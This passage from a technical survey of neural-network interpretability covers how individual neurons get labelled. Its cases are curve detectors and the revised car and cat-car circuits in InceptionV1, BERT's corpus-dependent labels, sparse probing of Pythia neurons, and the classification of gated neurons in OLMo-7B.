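The weight reading comes from the connections between these neurons and smaller, cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, 3a. When a 3a detector and a 3b detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid between them form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. At each point along that curve, the 3b neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve running in the right direction. 3a detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the same curve. This pattern rotates with each 3b neuron's preferred orientation.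 But a 3b curve detector has about 6,400 multiplied-out weights from 3a, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many of the smaller ones.

The reading fits a difference between the two layers. The 3a detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which *Curve Detectors* calls echoes. The 3b detectors have no echoes, as one would expect if negative weights from the opposing detectors cancel them.

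Most of the tests on photographs used one neuron, number 379 in layer 3b. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so a list of top-activating examples could easily have led someone to call it a "clock detector". To check the whole range, Cammarata sampled crops from each band of activation and labelled more than 800 by hand without seeing their activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", the last for curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Strong activations went with clear curves and weak ones with flat, broken or tilted curves. The neuron's weighted sum of inputs was most negative for opposing curves.

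However, strong activations are very rare. The neuron fires on 11 percent of crops, usually weakly, and the labels are most mixed among the crops where it fires weakly. It also fires weakly or not at all on most of the crops labelled as curves. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors, which matter a lot when clear curves are so uncommon, and therefore does not report how many curves the neuron detects.

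It does report how much of the neuron's total output comes from curves, calculated by multiplying each activation level by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent. By the same measure, true cases accounted for 43 percent of the output of the "A and B" neuron with ten small extra weights, so a neuron with a very well-supported reading does only somewhat better than one built to be misleading.

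*Curve Detectors* puts the other 45 percent down to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The evidence for labelling mistakes comes from attribution, which multiplies each 3a neuron's activation by its weight to find what drove 3b:379 on a given crop. When the group turned the results into pictures, many crops labelled "unrelated" showed faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge by eye, because staring at hundreds of curves produces afterimages. But the pictures are made of the patterns that the 3a neurons prefer, so if a 3a curve detector had fired on something else, the picture would still show a curve. Attribution is therefore stronger evidence against the clock explanation than against errors in the earlier layer.

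Drawings avoid the labelling problem because whoever draws a curve knows its radius and orientation. Simple drawn curves activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, mainly when one arm lined up with part of the preferred curve. The response grew steadily as the corner became rounder. Straight edges also had some effect within a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius.

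The drawings also showed that changes in radius or orientation too small for a person to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. The weight reading does not reveal this sensitivity. The neurons respond to curves in general, but the strength of their response to a particular curve is erratic.

In another test, the group rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. As its activation gradually fell, that of the neuron with the next orientation rose. Together, the neurons in the family cover all orientations, apart from some gaps. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same early layers later revealed more curve detectors that fill some of these gaps.

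All of this is strong evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire. Olah and colleagues add that it doesn't rule out another, rarer cause.

### Neurons written by hand

If the weight reading is right, someone who knows only the reading should be able to write weights that do the same job. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, from simple line detectors up to curve detectors, without any training. On drawn curves, the hand-written neurons approximated those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations.

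Few readings of trained neurons have been tested this strictly. A programmer could not work out which numbers to put in the grid from a vague description such as "responds to roundish things". The result also means that the many small weights nobody understood aren't needed for the main response to a drawn curve.

Those weights could still matter on photographs, which can contain fur, clutter and blur that drawings lack. Weak firings on such features make up a good part of the 45 percent. The later layers of InceptionV1 were also trained with the exact activations of the original neurons, including weak and erratic ones. So a replacement could closely match the originals on drawings and still reduce the network's accuracy somewhat when used in their place.

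### The car that seemed to hide among dogs

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit that influenced the field for years. Layer 4c has a car neuron that is easy to read. Its weights to the next layer are spread over a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than going to another car neuron as one would expect.

Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was saving neurons, and called it superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a few dog neurons could also carry the car signal with little loss, leaving more neurons for other things. The mixing looked deliberate to them because the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed the car signal with others.

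For this to work as storage, a later unit has to recover the car signal from the combined activity of the dog neurons. Suppose the car neuron excites three dog neurons, each with a weight of 1, while a photograph of a dog usually excites only one. A later neuron with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −2 then computes 3 − 2 = 1 for a car and usually stays at zero for a dog.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no such unit exists and that "nothing reads that combination". The essay calls the circuit ordinary generalisation and composition. It adds that the group showed no other circuit of this kind, that Cammarata never saw another, and that to Cammarata's knowledge nobody has published one.

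The weights from the car neuron to the supposed dog neurons were real, but *Zoom In* misread what they were for. It used the weights leading into the dog neurons to infer how the network used the signal, but that depended on the weights leading out of them.

The name "dog neuron" also seems to have been wrong. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes the re-examination in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Cammarata's team had AI agents trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as the front of a car or the face of a dog. The signal then continues into separate circuits for cars and for dogs. On this account, a later car neuron can use "faces the camera" as one piece of evidence among several, without having to decode a pattern across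 many neurons.

The original label came partly from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, and the team found that the procedure tends to get stuck on dog-like images. Looking at photographs from the dataset doesn't help much, because they have the same imbalance. If dogs outnumber cars ten to one and the same share of each faces the camera, a detector of front-facing objects will fire on ten dogs for every car. *Zoom In* had described visualisation and dataset examples as already quite a strong argument when taken together. Here both were biased towards dogs for the same reason, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

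### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata has also withdrawn the group's account of its best-known polysemantic neuron, number 55 in layer 4e. *Zoom In* listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs as the things that excite it. Olah and colleagues rejected the possibility that these had something in common, saying that the visualisations showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature".

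Cammarata's team now thinks the cats and cars that excite the neuron share a V shape. According to Leiphone, the neuron also fires on the pointed faces of foxes, on jets of flame and on the V of water from a fireboat. The team changed the visualisation procedure to keep it close to the activations that real photographs produce, which removed much of the stray fur and whiskers. They also looked at what pushes the neuron's sum furthest below zero, and found round faces, balls and wheels. ReLU turns all these negative sums into zero, so the neuron passes the same value to later layers for a ball as for a blank wall. But the negative sums still help to choose between readings, because "V shape rather than round" explains why a ball would suppress the neuron and "cats or cars" doesn't.

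The discussion under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates this kind of mistake. Someone studies a unit that goes up when a system gets warmer, notices that it also goes up when two separate gases mix, and decides that it must be polysemantic. In fact the unit tracks entropy, a single meaning that the observer hadn't thought of.

The new reading also has weak points. A V is a very common shape, and it explains the neuron's response to pointed faces better than its response to furry legs. The curve experiments suggest how to test the reading. If it is right, a plain V on a blank background should excite the neuron strongly, even without fur or shiny metal, and the activation should fall as the point of the V becomes rounder. A cat with an unusually round face should also excite the neuron less than a fox does.

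### Retrained and smaller versions

Two neurons are weak evidence about a whole network, and the group originally found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and visualisation tools that made the problem look worse than it was. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

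The 99 to 100 percent is the share of neurons that make sense to an observer, whereas the 55 percent for 3b:379 comes from comparing a label with the neuron's output across all its activations, including the weak ones. The curve neuron would surely count as easy to interpret, even though its label leaves nearly half of its output unexplained. The 99 to 100 percent is still a striking change for a layer in which the same group could once read almost nothing.

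The essay also compares versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a lack of space caused unrelated features to share neurons, small networks should be much harder to read than large ones. Cammarata found networks of every size readable. The smaller networks had broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds.

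Leiphone describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so signals can't bypass the layer. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and replaced ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to circles.

That is evidence against arbitrary packing in layer 3b, but an early layer may not be the best place to look for such packing. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks packed features together when each feature was rare, and dropped the less important ones when features were common. Curves and circles are common. The 3b curve neuron fires on about one crop in nine, many times more often than a fireboat detector would. Compressing a later layer, where the categories are specific and rare, would be a harder test of superposition. The comparison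 across sizes covers those layers, though with less extreme compression.

The two sides also disagree about sparse autoencoders. Cammarata found that the features these autoencoders extract respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suspects that the method creates some of what it seems to find. Yet in the early layers of InceptionV1, the same method split some polysemantic neurons into more specific units and found the missing curve detectors. Both results can be true if autoencoders work better on some layers than on others.

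### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes the odd mixtures that some neurons respond to to gradual spread during training, rather than to lack of space. The same process took one neuron from "iy" to "do it yourself". The essay calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that puts out smaller branches. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that responds at first to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call it polysemantic.

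The idea goes back to *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on before watching neurons develop over training. The new essay reports that the pattern holds wherever Cammarata has looked since, including in the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still gives messy deep layers when retrained. Its least legible neurons had grown too far into neighbouring territory.

However, a person can connect almost any two things with enough steps. Getting from flowers to broccoli takes four or five, and someone could get from flowers to fire engines in the same number. A plausible chain is therefore weak evidence when a researcher constructs it after seeing the trained neuron. Snapshots from training are much better evidence because, if the theory is right, the intermediate cases should appear before the distant ones. It would also help to know how often people find equally convincing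 chains between randomly paired images. Sharkey and colleagues want the same check for themes in top-activating examples.

### Replies to the essay

Several researchers objected that the essay's conclusions go too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), an article on Newsroom America, summarises some of their responses, which *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings is understood by anyone, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

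Hilton's objection concerns today's largest models and does not affect the findings on InceptionV1. "Hunch" seems fair for the claim that recursive generalization explains polysemantic neurons in general, but less so for the car circuit, where Cammarata makes a definite claim about a public network that anyone can refute by finding a unit that reads the combination. The essay is labelled a "working hypothesis". Cammarata extends the hypothesis to language models with a preliminary estimate that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, but the vision experiments can't establish that. In reply, inneratom-ai tested 23 language models but no image models.

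testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of the field was to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. This bears on the cat-and-car neuron. In a collection of ordinary pet and traffic photographs, "cats and cars" and "V shapes" might predict nearly the same firings, and nobody would have much reason to prefer one. The two readings come apart on flames, fireboats and drawings, which is where a wrong label would let its user down.

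Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The curve detectors give a small example of a combination that matters. A curve oriented between the preferred angles of two neighbouring neurons partially activates both, and its angle can be recovered only by comparing the two activations. One activation is not enough, even though each neuron's label is correct, because a weak response could equally come from a faint or broken curve at exactly the preferred angle.

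## BERT and Pythia neurons whose apparent meaning depends on the text sampled

A neuron can appear to compute different things depending on the text used to study it, even though its actual computation stays the same. For language models, much of the worry about this goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran four collections of text through one trained model and found that the same neuron often seemed to mean different things in different collections.

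### One unit, several labels

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. It adds a marker token to the start of each sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used the final layer's vector at that marker as a summary of the sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron. They then searched 624,712 sentences for the ones that gave a neuron its highest values. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels.

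Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about what particular songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

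To find out how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences had the highest activations for a neuron, had the highest activations for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or were chosen at random. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences to count.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences in a pattern |
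|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. That average probably comes from only a few neurons, because the 25 sets are the total for all four corpora.

Random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, and those patterns covered as many sentences. A clear theme in ten sentences is therefore no evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

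Unlike MLP neurons, BERT's 768 entries belong to the residual stream, where directions can carry meaning but no single entry is special. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, do not count such entries as neurons, and point out that they would look polysemantic even in a model without superposition. An MLP neuron passes its summed input through its own ReLU or similar function, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. The BERT result is therefore weak evidence that MLP neurons lack clear meanings, but much better evidence that the usual way of labelling units can't establish whether they have them.

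### Why the corpora disagree

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the changing labels mainly to where BERT places sentences in its vector space. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, so each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The sentence furthest along a direction in one region need not resemble the furthest sentence in another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest sentences in a region are often neighbours that share a topic. A reader then sees a theme that comes from this clustering and has little to do with the direction.

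As a test, they compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010 when they had not. The difference was statistically clear overall, though not in either Wikipedia corpus alone. Both overlaps are tiny, so there could be other substantial causes.

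Another cause is that a few unusual texts can appear in the top tens of many neurons. In the Quora data, the 1 percent of questions furthest from the rest take up 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about slang in a Dr. Dre song is in the top ten of 56 neurons, which may be a large part of why neuron 221 seemed to be about songs. However, the labels still changed with the text sampled after the team removed the most distant 10 percent of questions. Annotators were a third source of error, as one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

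Some directions did keep their meaning. The team divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, token frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs. Only 1.6 percent rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, but that is about 25 times the share expected if the corpora were unrelated. These tokens were mostly words like "can", "is" and "was", which are hard to notice as the theme of ten sentences. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts found across datasets as entirely unrelated, which is too strong given these counts.

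A neuron could cause the same confusion even if its weights were read correctly. Suppose its sum is 3 for a question about a song, 2 for a sentence that opens with a date, 1 for a character reaching into a pocket and 0 for everything else, and that each of the first three occurs in only one corpus. Someone who looked at the top examples from each corpus would write down three rules, each true in the corpus it came from. Taking the top ten from the combined corpora wouldn't help, because all ten would be about songs. This may be common in BERT, where in 62 percent of comparisons between two corpora, every one of the top ten activations in one corpus was higher than all of the top ten in the other. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines strongly activating passages from chat logs and web pages before counting how many concepts a neuron has.

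van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, made a similar comparison with the units of sparse autoencoders, using a language model to write the labels. One unit's label was product descriptions on general web text, disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, and assembly-language comments on computer code. Another unit's labels were about bacteria and disease in prose and about computer viruses in code, which could well be one broad idea of infection. But some of the variation is noise. Five random draws from a single corpus gave a third unit labels that ranged from sections of academic papers to technical questions on forums. When a label changes with the corpus, it might have changed anyway.

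### What the largest activations leave out

Top-activating examples come from one extreme of a neuron's range, and in the earlier example with ten small weights they left out most of the false firings. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a real neuron's effect such examples account for. They removed the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

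| Photographs with the highest activation | Share of all photographs | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

One established labelling method uses the top 15 photographs and another uses the top 100. Each of these photographs matters about eight times as much as an average one, but together they account for very little of the total effect. The measure somewhat understates their share because it ignores signs, so thousands of tiny changes that help on one photograph and hurt on another add to the total instead of cancelling out.

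Photographs that activate a neuron less strongly may also show something different from those that activate it most. One ResNet-50 neuron activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) therefore assigns each concept a range of activations around the neuron's average for that concept.

Top examples also cannot show when a neuron fails to fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a common error in which the strongest inputs all share a concept, but many other inputs with that concept don't activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that fires only on dogs could be labelled "animals". Catching this mistake requires examples of animals that don't activate the neuron, which a list of its largest activations leaves out.

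### Starting from a concept

Sparse probing avoids this problem by starting from a concept and including examples without it. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, in seven sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 concepts. For "this text is in French", the procedure is:

1. Collect passages in French and in other languages, and label them.
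2. Run the model and average each MLP neuron's activation over each passage. (For a concept that belongs to one token, use the activation on that token.)
3. In each layer, keep the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differs most between French and the rest.
4. Train a linear classifier that can use only k of these neurons. With k = 1, it has to find the single neuron that best separates the two groups.
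5. On new passages, measure precision (the share of passages classified as French that are French) and recall (the share of French passages that the classifier finds). The F1 score combines the two.

Averaged over models and concepts, the best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.83 in its best layer, compared with 0.57 for a neuron picked at random.

The meaning of a high score depends on the examples without the concept. If a probe compares politicians' names only with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will also score highly. One neuron scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to lower the score much.

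### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues used high scores only to find candidate neurons. They then recorded each candidate's activation on every token, inside and outside the supposed context, so they checked weak activations as well as strong ones. In the smallest model, one neuron was active almost only on French text. Removing it increased the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In a model with 1 billion parameters, another neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword.

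This supports a label far better than ten sentences do, because it covers the neuron's whole range of activation, the text on which it doesn't fire, and its effect on the model. The labels still have exceptions, since the French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues stress that no sample can rule out a rare second cause. A single neuron also matters less in a large model. Removing one from the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

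A neuron that responds to French text would be hard to identify from its weights, even though its behaviour is easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a model has to add up many small clues to recognise a language. If so, a reading based on the few largest weights would miss most of the evidence the neuron uses.

### Neurons for "social security" and much else

The neurons for word pairs such as "social security" were much messier. The two tokens together have a meaning that neither has alone, so an early layer has to recognise the combination. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such pairs, using 2,000 snippets that ended in each pair, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different one, and 4,000 that ended in its second word after a different one. Many single neurons separated the pair from the rest almost perfectly, so "'social' and 'security'" would have seemed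 a correct rule for such a neuron on these snippets.

On ordinary text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 top-activating examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who relied on that list would conclude that the neuron detects a German word fragment. It would be more accurate to describe the neuron as an OR of many ANDs, meaning that it fires when any one of many specific token combinations appears.

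Suppose the previous word and the current word each add a fixed amount to a neuron's sum, and the neuron fires when the sum exceeds a threshold t. If both "social security" and "prime factors" make it fire, the four amounts total more than 2t. "Social factors" and "prime security" use the same four amounts, so at least one of them must also make the neuron fire. The weights would then imply a false firing that ordinary text might never reveal, since hardly anyone writes "prime security". Real neurons need not follow this exactly, because attention and normalisation can change the amounts from phrase to phrase.

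The model could still recover the pair by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on "social security" and mostly not on either word alone. Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ between neurons. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. As in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the rule describes the group of neurons better than it describes any one of them. Word pairs suit this scheme because only one pair can end at a given token, so two pairs are never present at once to interfere with each other.

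Gurnee and colleagues believe this is the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They found that individual neurons predict the word pairs better than random combinations of neurons do, so the neurons are not arbitrary directions, whereas BERT's entries seem to be. However, the researchers added up the three activations themselves. Unless a later unit does the same, the example has the weakness that Cammarata now sees in the old car circuit. The claim that the model has more features than neurons also rests on an argument about how many names and phrases it must represent, not on a count. This evidence therefore doesn't rule out Linsefors's view that MLP neurons don't use superposition, though that view still needs an explanation for why these neurons fire on so many phrases.

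### A signature in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a sign of superposition that requires no text: large input weights together with a strongly negative bias. The idea comes from a small construction that extends the pentagon of the toy models to n features, evenly spaced around a circle of radius α, with only one present at a time. Each feature has a ReLU neuron whose weight vector is the same as the feature's own vector. When a feature is present, its neuron's dot product is α² and that of each neighbouring neuron is α² cos(360°/n). As in the pentagon, the bias cancels the neighbours' value, so

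b = −α² cos(360°/n)

and for the correct neuron to produce 1,

α² (1 − cos(360°/n)) = 1

| Features on the circle | Length of each weight vector | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 50 | 11.3 | −126 |

As more features share the space, the weights must grow and the bias must become more negative. The trained Pythia models matched this prediction, and the product of weight length and bias clearly separated their early layers from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than later ones.

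The match is only suggestive, because every neuron in the construction fires for exactly one feature. Each neuron's weights are large because it reads from a crowded space, so the signature doesn't show that a neuron has several meanings. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction concerns the residual stream and that something other than superposition could produce the pattern. A plain AND also needs a negative bias, as it did in the networks Adler and colleagues trained.

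*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) later compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five different random starting points. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in the other copies that fired on the same inputs. Most of these neurons seemed to have a single, clear meaning, such as one letter of the alphabet or a comma in the previous token. They typically had the signature of large weights and large negative biases compared with other neurons in the same layer.

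The two findings are compatible, since one compares layers and the other compares neurons within a layer. Together they mean that the signature of large weights and a large negative bias cannot separate polysemantic neurons from those with one meaning. A reader can infer from it that a neuron is selective, but not whether one phrase or two hundred can make it fire.

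## The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of a single neuron in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text is public, and predicted that its activation would usually be positive. They then ran the model on about 20 million tokens of that text, and the activation was negative on more than two thirds of them.

### Six classes of gated neuron

The prediction came from a method that classifies gated neurons by their weights. Gerstner and Schütze measure the cosine similarities between a neuron's three vectors, w_gate, w_in and w_out, and count two vectors as related if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Values this far from zero almost never occur by chance, because OLMo-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors in a space that large typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 (1/√4096).

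Two of the cosines determine a neuron's class. The last column gives the number of neurons in each class in OLMo-7B.

| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | What the neuron does when w_gate·x is positive | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Related | Detects a direction and adds more of it | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens what w_in detects if a separate condition holds | 122,347 |
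| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Detects a direction and removes it | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens what w_in detects if a separate condition holds | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Detects a direction, then adds or removes it depending on w_in | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction that neither input vector detects | 192,377 |

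For example, a proportional change neuron might have "review" as both its gate and its output direction, and "the next token is a verb" as its linear input. When "review" is present in the stream, the neuron strengthens it if a verb is likely to come next and weakens it if not.

The table ignores the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, because flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together reverses it without changing what the neuron does. It also ignores the cosine between w_gate and w_in. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron "atypical" when this cosine doesn't fit the neuron's class. If w_gate and w_in are perpendicular and w_out lies halfway between them, w_out has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the neuron counts as atypical enrichment. The numbers above include atypical neurons, which make up 236 of the 260 in the enrichment class.

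The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Few neurons have cosines close to 1 or −1, and the orthogonal output neurons don't form a separate cluster around zero. Many of them fall just below the threshold for conditional enrichment, so they probably do a little conditional enrichment too.

Llama-3.2-3B is representative of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze classified. A quarter of its neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, write to a direction they detect. More than 80 percent of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which are less common in the last layers, where many neurons belong to the proportional change or depletion classes. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the earlier layers add related information about a subject, as when a neuron detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin", while the last layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They planned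 to test this by ablation.

### Two vectors with one name

In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular, but comparing them with token vectors often gives both the same name. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, in two dimensions, let w_gate be (1, 0), w_in be (0, 1) and "well" be the direction (1, 1). The two input vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with "well", so a reader would name both "well".

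They suggest this makes detection more precise. If both vectors were (1, 0), both dot products would be positive for half of all directions. With perpendicular vectors, both dot products are positive for only a quarter of all directions, centred on "well".

However, it also limits what a shared name can predict, because two vectors can both fit the same name and still have dot products of opposite sign with a particular input. For example, the input (2, −1) has a positive dot product with "well", but w_gate·x is 2 and w_in·x is −1.

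### The prediction

The neuron in question is 31.9634, which means neuron 9,634 in layer 31, the last layer. Its output vector closely matches the unembedding vectors of "again" and a few similar tokens. Both of its input vectors match "minus again", the opposite direction. Their cosines with w_out are −0.72 for w_gate and −0.85 for w_in, so it is a depletion neuron. (The 2025 paper prints w_in and w_out with the opposite signs. The signs here are those in *GLUScope*.)

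The cosine between w_gate and w_in is 0.72. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze reasoned that the dot products of two such similar vectors with the input would usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. They noted that only data could show whether this was true.

GLUScope is also the name of the tool they built for the purpose. It runs a model on text and sorts every activation of a neuron by the signs of its two dot products, which gives four combinations. For the "again" neuron, with dot products of 1 or −1 for the gate and 2 or −2 for the linear input, they work out as follows:

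| w_gate·x | w_in·x | Activation | Effect on "again" | Actual next token in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.46 | Adds it | No clear pattern |
| 1 | −2 | −1.46 | Subtracts it | "meanwhile", "instead", "later" |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Subtracts it | No clear pattern |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Adds it | Often "again" |

The gate was positive and the linear input negative in 67.7 percent of all cases. Both were negative in another 17.34 percent. The two combinations with a positive linear input made up the remaining 15 percent, so the two dot products had the same sign in at most a third of cases.

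### What evenly spread inputs would give

A short calculation shows how far this is from what the angle between the vectors suggests. Suppose that inputs point in every direction equally often. The signs of the two dot products depend only on the part of the input that lies in the plane containing w_gate and w_in, and that part is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle. The gate is positive on one half of the circle. The linear input is positive on another half, rotated by θ, the angle between the vectors. The gate is positive and the linear input negative on a wedge of angle θ, so

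P(gate positive, linear input negative) = θ/2π

The combination with the signs reversed has the same probability. Each of the two same-sign combinations has probability (π − θ)/2π. When the cosine of the two vectors is positive, θ is less than 90 degrees, so each opposite-sign combination has a probability below 25 percent. For a cosine of 0.7164, θ is 44.2 degrees.

| Signs | Evenly spread inputs | Observed |
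|---|---|---|
| Gate positive, linear input negative | 12.3% | 67.7% |
| Both negative | 37.7% | 17.3% |
| Linear input positive, gate either way | 50.0% | 15.0% |

The signs would match 75 percent of the time under this assumption about the inputs, so it was reasonable to expect them to match, but the assumption was wrong.

If a dataset contains the opposite of every input as often as the input itself, "gate positive, linear input negative" is exactly as common as "gate negative, linear input positive", so neither can exceed 50 percent. This holds for any two vectors, even opposite ones, and however unevenly the inputs are otherwise distributed. The figure of 67.7 percent therefore means that the inputs to this neuron lean to one side.

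The averages of the two dot products need not be far from zero to produce the observed shares. If the dot products followed normal distributions with a correlation of 0.72, the shares would be roughly reproduced with the gate's average one standard deviation above zero and the linear input's average one standard deviation below zero.

The names also cover only the part of each input vector that lies along w_out. The part perpendicular to w_out accounts for 48 percent of the squared length of w_gate and 27 percent of that of w_in, and the cosine between these two perpendicular parts is only about 0.28. On a token that has nothing to do with "again", the perpendicular parts alone determine the signs of the gate and the linear input. Even with evenly spread inputs, the gate would then be positive and the linear input negative 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.3 percent for the full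 vectors. Most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with "again", so for this neuron the perpendicular parts probably matter more often than the parts along w_out.

### A direction that most inputs share

Other models' inputs do favour one direction. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, averaged the residual stream vectors over many token positions. If the inputs were spread evenly in all directions, this average would be close to zero. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average vector was 33 to 44 percent as long as a typical residual stream vector.

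A neuron whose weights point partly against this average starts every token with a negative sum, even if it has no bias. Tuomi found that this was usual, including in Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama, which have gated neurons and no biases. When Tuomi removed the shared direction from the stream at one layer of Qwen, the share of token positions where neurons' gates were positive rose by about 30 percentage points. Removing an equal amount of a random direction had almost no effect.

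The shared direction also depends on the text. In Phi-2, the average for computer code has a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84 with the average for prose. A prompt made of one repeated token has a stronger effect and nearly eliminates the shared part of the neurons' input. With such a prompt, activations in layer 24 of Phi-2 were positive at 79 percent of positions, up from 9 percent, with no change to any weight.

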